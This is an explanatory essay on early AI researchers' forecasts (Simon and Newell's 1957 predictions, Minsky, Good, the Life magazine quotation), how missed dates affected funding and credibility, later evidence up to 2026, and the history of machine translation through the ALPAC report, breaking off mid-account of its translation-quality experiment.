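# How Premature Timing Claims Affected the Credibility of Correct Claims About AI

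## What is the difference between "AI is possible" and "AI is near"?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as proving theorems, translating a text or playing chess. The field took shape around a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Several of its founders believed that machines could eventually do whatever minds do, and some predicted when this would happen. The predicted dates passed without such machines, and funding for the research stopped in some places. People have since cited the missed dates as a reason to doubt both the founders' larger belief and anyone who says today that very capable AI is close. Whether these doubts are justified depends on what the founders claimed, and they usually made several claims at once.

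On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. No computer came near the title by November 1967. *Deep Blue*, by the machine's builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), reports that IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 over six games in May 1997. Deep Blue won a match and not the title, but this hardly matters because computers now play better than any human, so the forecast did come true, though it took forty years instead of ten.

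### Possibility, timing and method

A possibility claim is a claim that machines can reach some capability, with no date attached. Simon and Newell's possibility claim was that a computer can play chess better than any person, and it was true. A timing claim is about when the capability will arrive, and theirs was wrong by thirty years. A method claim is a claim that a particular technique will produce the capability. They made one of these too, but it is harder to judge whether it was right.

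Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were addressing people who solved numerical problems by known procedures. They said that most executive decisions are not like that. People handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that work most of the time. In the long extracts that Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints, Simon and Newell announce "the elements of a theory of heuristic (as contrasted with algorithmic) problem solving", which would both explain human thinking and let computers simulate it. They based their predictions on the first heuristic programs, and admitted that very few existed.

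Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of computer chess, puts an average game at 84 half-moves with about 38 legal choices at each. A machine that followed every line to the end would have to look at 38 to the power of 84 positions, a number with 133 digits. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, proposed two alternatives in 1950. He preferred Type B, a program that follows only the promising lines, as grandmasters do. A Type A program looks at nearly every move, but only to a limited depth. It scores the positions where it stops (a pawn might count 1, a rook 5, a queen 9, with something extra for good squares). It then works back to the present move by a procedure called minimax, which assumes that White always picks the highest score and Black the lowest.

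Shannon expected Type A programs to be slow and weak, but they were easy to write and improved as computers got faster. Ensmenger finds that minimax dominated the competitions by the end of the 1960s, and that programmers almost completely gave up on Type B in the 1970s.

Deep Blue came out of the Type A tradition. It had 480 purpose-built chess chips, and in its longer searches against Kasparov it examined an average of 126 million positions a second. IBM's history page, *Deep Blue*, credits brute force, but the machine's builders describe a more selective approach. Because strong players calculate far beyond the depth that any uniform search could reach, Campbell and colleagues gave up about two half-moves of general depth so that the machine could follow selected lines much further. They then spent most of the time between the lost match of 1996 and the rematch on the scoring function,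 which grew to more than 8,000 features. A member of the team says in IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming* that they solved chess "by, essentially, engineering", though with many selective elements underneath. Newell and Simon had also contributed to the rival method in 1958, when they and their colleague Clifford Shaw added to minimax a way of skipping whole branches of the search. So rules of thumb did contribute to the win, but a theory of how people think, which the 1957 talk had promised, contributed little.

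Simon and Newell could also have been right about the date and wrong about the method, if somebody had built a fast enough searching machine in 1967. If a program that imitated human players had beaten Kasparov in 1997, they would have been right about the method but not the date. The claims are not fully independent, though, because a machine that wins on time, or by the predicted technique, also proves that a machine can win. Missing the date doesn't prove that a machine can't win. The absence of a computer champion in November 1967 was compatible with one appearing in 1997, or never, though it might still count as some evidence against the possibility.

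Some people at the time distinguished the claim that AI is possible from the claim that it is near. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes Shannon telling a panel in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". Shannon added that such machines may well exist. He was affirming a possibility while doubting the current method, and he gave no date. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was less careful in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his well-known 1965 attack on the field. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the techniques of the day. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with those techniques, and a reader who took him literally would draw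 a far stronger conclusion than his arguments support.

Simon's broadest claim is hard to classify as one about possibility or timing. In the same 1957 talk, he said machines would improve until, "in a visible future", they could handle the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds. The sentence gives no date, so it reads as a possibility claim, but "visible" suggests soon. Muehlhauser, reading it next to the ten-year predictions, takes it to mean a few decades. Deep Blue's win did not settle the claim either way. Simon and William Chase wrote in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, but Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental insight. A possibility claim about chess and one about the whole of human thought need separate evidence.

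### Human-level AI, timelines and AI winters

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some authors have a more capable machine in mind. The "ultraintelligent machine" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 would far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level or more advanced AI will arrive. Forecasters do best to give probabilities over a range of dates, because a single year doesn't show how confident they are. The older sources rarely do this. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reports, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were. The figures therefore show how widely the group disagreed,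 but not how likely any one respondent thought a given date was.

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI. AI researchers introduced the phrase in 1984 as a warning about the future. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains a panel discussion that Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that expectations had risen too high and that disaster would follow. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, the phrase is a play on nuclear winter, and people feared that researchers would turn pessimistic, then the press would, then funders would make severe cuts, and serious research would end. Historians generally accept that a winter began in the late 1980s but disagree about the 1970s.

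### Chronology

The entries for 1987 and 1988 follow a 2014 version of the *AI winter* article.

- 1954: Georgetown University and IBM give the first public demonstration of machine translation, the translation of text from one human language to another by computer.
- 1956: The Dartmouth workshop brings together the founders of AI.
- 1957: Simon predicts a computer chess champion within ten years.
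- 1966: The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reports to the US government on machine translation.
- 1973: The Lighthill report, which Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned, criticises AI research.
- 1981: Japan announces its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers.
- 1984: McDermott's panel discusses the danger of an "AI winter".
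- 1987: The market for Lisp machines, computers specialised for AI programs, collapses.
- 1988: The Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military programme, cancels new spending on AI.
- 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov.
- 2026: Researchers still disagree about whether any machine has reached human-level AI.

### What a missed date can damage

A forecaster who gets the date wrong can lose funding for the research. He can also lose standing, and people may stop listening to him or his colleagues. His audience may also conclude that AI is impossible.

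Machine translation researchers raised expectations in the 1950s that they could not meet. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years after ALPAC's report, though in another history, *Machine Translation*, he writes that most funding ended for a decade. The general public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless. For years an interest in it was "almost shameful", and people kept quiet about it.

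Yet in its best-known sentence, which Hutchins (2014) quotes, the report finds "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". This is a bleak statement about timing, but much of the audience took it as a claim that machine translation was impossible. The research revived in the 1980s with new approaches, and machine translation is now in everyday use.

Simon, by contrast, received major honours after his ten-year deadline passed in 1967. He and Newell shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1975, and he won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. These prizes are limited evidence of his credibility at the time, since they reward work done years before. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that by 1975 other people were increasingly questioning whether Newell and Simon's approaches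 could work. Still, the famous missed date did not make Simon a figure of ridicule among those who give out honours, and he never disowned it. When the philosopher William Rapaport e-mailed him for a citation, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

Funding is much the easiest of these losses to trace, because a cancelled programme has a date and a sum, while a change of mind among thousands of scientists leaves only scattered evidence. Haigh observes that AI researchers who write the history of their own field have built it around shifts in government funding. Readers of such a history easily infer from a loss of funding that people stopped believing in AI, and writers often offer the first as proof of the second.

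Funding is weak evidence of whether people believed human-level AI was possible. Sponsors cut budgets for reasons unrelated to that belief. In 1973, for instance, Congress forbade ARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for most American AI research, to fund work without direct military relevance. A sponsor may also be quite sure that human-level AI is possible, think it is fifty years away, and sensibly spend the money on something else. Funding can also grow without the belief. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, largely because of enthusiasm for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. Muehlhauser finds that few experts in those years were discussing human-level AI even as a medium-term prospect. Evidence of what people believed about possibility has to come from what they wrote, how they answered surveys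 and whether newcomers kept joining the field.

### The popular account

In the usual account, early AI researchers promised that machines would soon match the human mind. When this did not happen, disappointed sponsors cut off funding, once in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and the idea of human-level AI lost its credibility.

Nobody seriously disputes that some founders gave dates and missed them, though Muehlhauser shows that later writers have exaggerated several of the most quoted predictions. But Haigh denies that the field as a whole had a winter in the 1970s, pointing out that membership of the main American computing society's AI group almost tripled between 1973 and 1978. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Haigh also finds it unclear how, or whether, the Lighthill report led to cuts outside Britain. In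 Muehlhauser's reading, the promises that failed in the 1980s were mostly about commercial expert systems, so the crash that followed was not a judgment on a forecast of human-level AI.

Muehlhauser finds that experts largely stopped talking about human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the failed forecasts. This is evidence that the claim "AI is near" lost credibility with them, but they could still have believed that AI was possible.

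## What did the first AI researchers predict, and how did it turn out?

The chess forecast was one of four that Simon and Newell made in their 1957 talk, all for the next ten years. They also said that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, that a computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in a chapter on Simon, quote the second half of the psychology forecast, which allowed a theory to consist instead of "qualitative statements" about the characteristics of programs.

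In the talk, Simon supported these forecasts by describing programs that already ran. In the extracts that Conversable Economist reprints, one program could tell a letter O from a letter A. Another, which he had written with Newell and Shaw, found proofs of theorems, and the three also used it to predict how people solve such problems. Other computers played checkers fairly well or played rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint, and a "competent judge" had told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting.

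The researchers based each forecast on something a program had done on a small scale in 1957, and assumed the full achievement would follow within a decade. A 1982 Fortune article, which Muehlhauser quotes, calls this the "first-step fallacy". People mistake success with a simple system for the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. When they try the next step, the number of possibilities the program has to consider grows so quickly that it would need an impractical amount of computation.

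### The outcome of the 1957 forecasts

Deep Blue's win in 1997 did not convince everyone that the chess forecast had come true. In a mailing-list post that October, Lee Daniel Crocker (1997) wrote that the machine would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds for the title, because IBM had tuned it to beat Kasparov. His objection was reasonable at the time, but ten years later ordinary personal computers ran programs of comparable strength.

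At least one sceptic about computer chess also changed his mind. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints part of a 1979 interview with David Levy, a chess player who had beaten a strong program that year. Six years earlier Levy had speculated that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the turn of the century, and had said that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979 he was sure that a computer would become a "terrifyingly good" champion. Levy had at first doubted that a computer would ever become champion, unlike Simon and Newell, who were wrong about when it would happen.

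The theorem forecast is harder to date, because Simon and Newell did not say what makes a theorem important or how much of the discovery the machine has to do by itself. Their own program proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. When Simon wrote to tell him, Russell replied that he wished he and Whitehead had known this was possible before they "wasted 10 years doing it by hand", according to Simon's obituary in The New York Times (2001). But mathematicians already knew those theorems, and the forecast was about a new one.

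The best evidence that a computer has now done this is a set of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, written by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that one of the results is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. OpenAI warns that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to decide whether the theorem is new and important. If at least one result is valid, new and important, the forecast has come true, at most 59 years late.

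Nobody can say when the music forecast was met, because it doesn't specify which critics, or how many, have to approve. The psychology forecast is also ambiguous. Most psychological theories in 1967 were not runnable programs, so on a strict reading it failed. But a theory that describes the mind in words as a processor of information might pass as a "qualitative statement" about programs, and by that standard Simon could count much of psychology in his favor.

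Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, cites an interview in Stewart (1994), *Herbert A. Simon*, for Simon's claim that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. No computer had yet beaten the champion in 1994. Simon had given chess ten years in 1957, and four times that would be 1997, so if Langlois reports the remark correctly, Simon was making a new forecast, and this time he got the year right. But his claim that all his other predictions had come true is far too generous, because it leaves out what he wrote in 1960.

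### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon contributed an essay, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, to a volume for the tenth anniversary of his business school. It contains one of the most quoted forecasts in the history of AI, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Lists on the web, such as *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, often leave out the context and date the sentence to 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985.

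Muehlhauser finds it unclear whether Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in certain jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment, some services and "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving".

The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage is that each task should go to whoever is relatively better at it, so a person who is worse than a machine at everything still has a comparative advantage in something. In Simon's own example, which Langlois quotes, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Although the computers are better at both jobs, a firm would use them for the arithmetic, and its share of stenographers would rise. The jobs Simon left to people are therefore not evidence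 that he thought machines would be unable to do them. He also marked the change of subject by beginning the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically".

Other passages in the essay support the stronger reading. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Simon's prediction that in much less than 25 years people would have the "technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations". Simon added, in a passage that Langlois quotes, that a prediction of this kind "says nothing of how we shall use them". He thought it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving and information-handling capabilities "within the next decade", but wrote, "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs."

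Simon expected machines to match the brain by about 1970 and to be capable of all human work by about 1980. Human-level AI covers only intellectual work, so his date for it was ten years earlier than the famous quotation suggests. Muehlhauser's caution is partly justified, because Simon was writing about business organisations, and the functions in a company don't obviously include composing a symphony. But "any work that a man can do" is hard to limit to offices and factories.

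Simon's essay was much more accurate about employment. He expected machines to take over routine work while people moved towards maintenance, management, design and personal service. Langlois thinks that these predictions "hold up remarkably well". Simon was right about much of this even though the machines that were supposed to match the brain by 1970 did not exist, because a firm can assign routine work to a machine that is good at very little else.

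### Minsky and Good

Marvin Minsky, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, was more careful at first. In 1961, when he was 33, he said he was "very optimistic" and that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He died in 2016. In a 1961 panel discussion on what computers could do, he thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. He seems to have thought that the hardware was nearly good enough and that what was missing was mostly programming. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone of the 2010s is 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704.

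In 1967, Marvin Minsky predicted without hedging that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. He was "convinced" that by then "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997.

I. J. Good gave more dates than any other early forecaster, and he was unusual in attaching some uncertainty to them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. The guess applied only if people built such a brain within the next hundred years, which Good considered "odds on", meaning more likely than not. He therefore left room for a chance of up to a half that it would come after 2059 or never.

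Good also explained in 1962 how he thought it would happen. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, people could then probably build one with the intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, one with the intelligence of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine and ask it to design a better and cheaper one, and an "explosive development in science" would follow. He guessed 1978 as the date for all of this and estimated the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

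By 1965 Good would say only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" before the end of the century. In 1970 he predicted one for "c. 1994 ± 10", or between 1984 and 2004. His 1962 forecast had been for 16 years ahead and this one was for 24, so the expected date had moved from 1978 to 1994. Good did revise his estimate, but the later range also proved wrong.

### The Life magazine quotation

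The most extreme forecast in circulation comes from *Meet Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach's November 1970 article in Life magazine. Darrach quotes Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would reach genius level.

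Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser cites one history of AI that reports Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, another that reports he "vehemently denied" the statement, and an interview published in 1997 in which he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. According to Raphael, Darrach described seeing the robot Shakey roll from office to office, but the laboratory was changing computers at the time and had demonstrated nothing to him.

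Some of Darrach's errors can be confirmed without a witness. He misspells the robot's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He also writes that Shakey, with the right equipment and instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, but the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky's later account of his views is not fully reliable either. He recalled agreeing around 1970 with John McCarthy, another of the founders, that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no source for Minsky endorsing this before 1981, and nothing similar from McCarthy before 1977. He also could not find a copy of the rebuttal. Darrach claimed that other researchers considered Minsky's timetable wishful and asked for 15 years, which is still very optimistic, but this comes from the same unreliable article. A denied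 quotation in an article with so many mistakes is poor evidence of what Minsky predicted, though he may well have said something bold to Darrach. His own published sentence from 1967 is better evidence.

### What other researchers expected

The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider was much less certain about dates. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he looked forward to a partnership in which people set the goals and computers did the routine work. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it before machines could manage without people, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He later ran ARPA's computing office, so at least one important sponsor had not counted on a thinking machine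 by 1970.

Shannon wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose, but he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky argue for optimism at the 1961 panel. He admitted that he was no expert on computers, but he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

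The Dartmouth founders' proposal was also more modest than the most famous forecasts. An introduction to one of Minsky's papers, *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, quotes their hope that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more problems in a summer. One of these problems was making machines use language. The meeting produced no dramatic advance, but the founders had not promised a machine with human intelligence by the end of the summer.

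Few respondents to the only early survey, from 1972, shared Simon's timetable. Only about 18 of the 67 computer scientists expected adult human-level machines within 20 years. The median prediction fell between 1992 and 2022. The 42% who said more than 50 years were the only group whose prediction had not failed by 2022. But the survey came five years after the deadline for the chess forecast, and some respondents may have been more optimistic in 1960.

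These sources suggest why the famous quotations give a misleading picture of the field. Muehlhauser finds that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of how fast AI would progress. He suspects that people who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The collection of published forecasts he examined contains only five made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists. Later writers therefore had few dated forecasts to quote, and the bold ones are more entertaining.

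The optimists included leaders of the field, though. Haigh points out that Minsky, Simon, Newell and McCarthy founded the three leading AI laboratories and were four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award. McCarthy reportedly started the Stanford laboratory in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, although that report dates from 1988. Anyone who listened to AI's best-known leaders in the 1960s would have heard a lot of confidence about the next twenty years. The quotations are a fair sample of those leaders' views, but we can learn little from them about the people who published no dates.

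### Where the founders' claims stand in 2026

The founders were right about what was possible in chess, and very probably right about theorems. People still disagree about their largest claim, that machines can do the full range of intellectual work, partly because they disagree about what would count. People in this debate usually use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for most people means something close to human-level AI.

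People who think AGI has arrived can point to how quickly AI systems have caught up with humans on tests of general ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored under 1%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% when connected to the test through the foundation's standard software. With software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, it scored 99.9%. Also in September, Expansión published an article titled *AGI has arrived*.

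The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, disputes that it is. Open-ended work gives better evidence for their side than any test score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Those agents ran on an older model than Astra. Still, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and described it as a system that handles well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

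In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress.

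The evidence from open-ended research suggests that no machine has reached human-level AI. Minsky's 1967 prediction, that few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, is easier to satisfy. It could be true of a machine that works in almost every field but is still worse than a good professional in many of them. On that reading, his prediction was roughly right but came true about thirty years late. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass the cleverest person at everything, and none of this evidence comes close to showing that a machine can do so.

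The claims about methods have fared worse. Haigh writes that the founders "consistently and spectacularly overestimated" what their methods could do. All four prizewinners preferred symbolic programs, which manipulate symbols by coded rules of logic, to networks of simulated neurons. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from data. If one of them proves to have reached human-level AI, it will have confirmed the founders' largest claim about what was possible, using a technique they mostly passed over.

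| Forecast | Stated date | Date met, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997, when Deep Blue beat the champion in a match |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 2026 at the latest, if an important result among OpenAI's manuscripts holds up; Simon thought it met by 1994 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1967 | No clear date; Simon thought it met by 1994 |
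| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Missed on a strict reading; Simon thought it met by 1994 |
| Simon, 1960: machines duplicate the brain's problem-solving | 1970 | Missed; contested in 2026 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 | Missed; not met in 2026, since it includes all manual work |
| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Our lifetime" | Not met when Minsky died in 2016; contested in 2026 |
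| Minsky, 1967: few compartments of intellect remain outside the machine's realm | About 1992 to 1997 | Missed; arguably met by 2026, as AI systems now work in most intellectual fields |
| Life magazine, 1970, in words that Minsky denied: a machine has average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed; contested in 2026 |
| Good, 1962: a machine sets off an explosive development in science | 1978 | Missed; not met in 2026 |
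| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine exists | 1984 to 2004 | Missed; not met in 2026 |

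## Why did the ALPAC report end support for machine translation?

Machine translation researchers made a forecast with a time limit almost four years before Simon and Newell did, and US government agencies then spent millions of dollars on the research. In 1964 a committee called ALPAC began to advise those agencies on what to keep funding. It told them that machines translated badly and that human translators were already doing the job for less money.

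### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. According to IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, an operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the machine translated each one in six or seven seconds. The program had a vocabulary of 250 Russian words and six rules.

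The rules relied on numbered signs that linguists at Georgetown University had attached to words in the program's glossary. In Russian, "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, with the words the other way round. The linguists gave *gyeneral* the sign 21 and *mayor* the sign 110. Whenever the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two English words in reverse order. Another rule used the sign on the preceding word to choose whether to translate the Russian word *o* as "about" or "of", so *nauka o* came out as "science of".

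Once they had the six rules, the linguists tested them by writing Russian sentences and working out where the signs had to go for each sentence to translate correctly. At the demonstration, the rules covered every word in every sentence, so nothing the operator typed was new to the program.

Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist who started the project, made all three kinds of claim. He said the experiment had "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible. He estimated that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules. He predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other.

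Press reports repeated the estimate of three to five years but differed on what would be achieved in that time. Plumb (1954) reported in The New York Times that IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a purpose-built translating machine within that period, and that the Georgetown scholars believed they could finish the "literary" end of the system in the same time. In the New York Herald Tribune, Ubell (1954) reported that Dostert expected machines to read Russian text without punched cards within three to five years. A Toronto headline collected in *Georgetown-IBM experiment* was "Electronic translations possible in five years". According to the website History of Information, some participants claimed that machine translation would be a "solved problem" within that period. Dostert was more cautious in the press release, but he did give a timeframe, which ended in 1959.

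Hutchins (2005) writes in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that the demonstration stimulated massive funding in the United States and inspired projects throughout the world.

### Bar-Hillel's argument

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Hebrew University began working on machine translation in 1951. Bar-Hillel (1962) recalled that researchers disagreed almost from the start about whether fully automatic translation of good quality was a reasonable goal, and that he was one of the doubters. Bar-Hillel (1953) made a timing claim before the Georgetown demonstration, writing that fully automatic, high-accuracy translation "seems out of the question in the near future".

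By the end of the decade, Bar-Hillel had gone further. *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959), a survey for the US Office of Naval Research, called the aim unreasonable and proposed a lower one. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) tried to prove the point with one short sentence, "The box was in the pen." The 1959 report had already used the sentence in a story about a boy called Little John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it.

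"Pen" can mean a writing tool or a small enclosure where children play. In Bar-Hillel's sentence about a toy box, anyone who knows English well picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Grammar can't settle it, because both meanings are nouns that fit the same place in the sentence. The reader relies on knowing that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Dictionaries don't contain this kind of fact, so a translating machine would also need something like a universal encyclopedia. Bar-Hillel dismissed that idea as fantasy, because people know a practically unlimited number of such facts. He concluded that no existing or imaginable program would find the right meaning. By high quality he meant the standard of an average human translator, not perfection.

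Bar-Hillel argues that the task is impossible, as his title suggests, and he gives no date. But his main premise concerns a method, because he assumes that a machine can know only what people have written into it, fact by fact. If a machine could learn such facts another way, his example would no longer show that the task was impossible.

Bar-Hillel's objection was also narrow, applying only to translation that was both fully automatic and of high quality. A heading in the table of contents of his longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), describes commercial, partly mechanised translation of high quality as attainable in the near future. In the 1959 version, he encouraged his colleagues to keep investigating basic problems, including "machines that will learn to translate", as long as they did not discourage people who wanted to build a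 modest labour-saving system.

Researchers in Britain replied at once. Masterman (1959) proposed finding what Bar-Hillel's examples had in common and dealing with that. She argued that fully automatic, "reasonably idiomatic" translation was feasible, which is a lower standard than the one he had attacked. Ellis (1959), in *Human Translateability Test*, read "The box was in the pen" and a similar sentence about an inkstand to eight people without context. Responses included "It doesn't make sense" and a question about whether "pen" meant a penitentiary. So people need context too, but this is a weak answer to Bar-Hillel, who had supplied the context and argued that a machine still couldn't use it.

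### What the committee had to decide

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for an advisory committee on behalf of the NSF, the Defense Department and the CIA, which had all funded machine translation research for about a decade. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had doubted Minsky's optimism at the 1961 panel. Two other members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and, as Hutchins notes, become disillusioned with it.

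In the preface to its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, ALPAC accepted two justifications for the agencies' spending. The research could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it could clearly promise to cut costs early, improve performance substantially or meet an operational need. ALPAC decided that practical aims had motivated much of the work, and it judged machine translation by those aims.

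ALPAC set aside the intellectual ground for supporting research when it assessed translation, but used it to defend linguistics, which it wanted the government to support "as science" whether or not anyone could foresee a practical use. Hutchins's claim that ALPAC rejected this ground is therefore a little too strong.

### Was there a shortage of translators?

The ALPAC report devoted the first half of its main text to the supply of human translation. The federal employment office in Washington had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government agency that sent work to specialists at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

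Forty-five information offices, most of them in government, had told Congress that a lack of translators limited their work. ALPAC wrote to all of them again and got 25 replies. Nine said clearly that they had been short of translators, but seven of these blamed a lack of authorised posts and only one a lack of qualified people. The committee concluded that the shortage was a budget problem, not a research problem.

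ALPAC also questioned how much translation anyone needed. About three quarters of the papers summarised in *Physics Abstracts* were already in English, and several studies indicated that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. The committee estimated that the government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and said it was puzzled that agencies wanted to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry" with fewer than 5,000 workers.

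### How good were the machines?

ALPAC defined machine translation as turning source text into useful target text with no human translation or editing. It found that nobody had yet translated general scientific text this way. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct it. The corrected version took slightly longer to produce than an ordinary translation and cost more.

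The committee had one of its members, the psychologist John Carroll, measure translation quality directly. He used four passages from a Russian book about machines and thought, each in six English translations, three by people and three by computers. He drew 36 sentences at random from each passage, 144 in all, and divided their translations into six sets so that nobody rated two translations of the same sentence. The raters were 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 people who read scientific Russian well.

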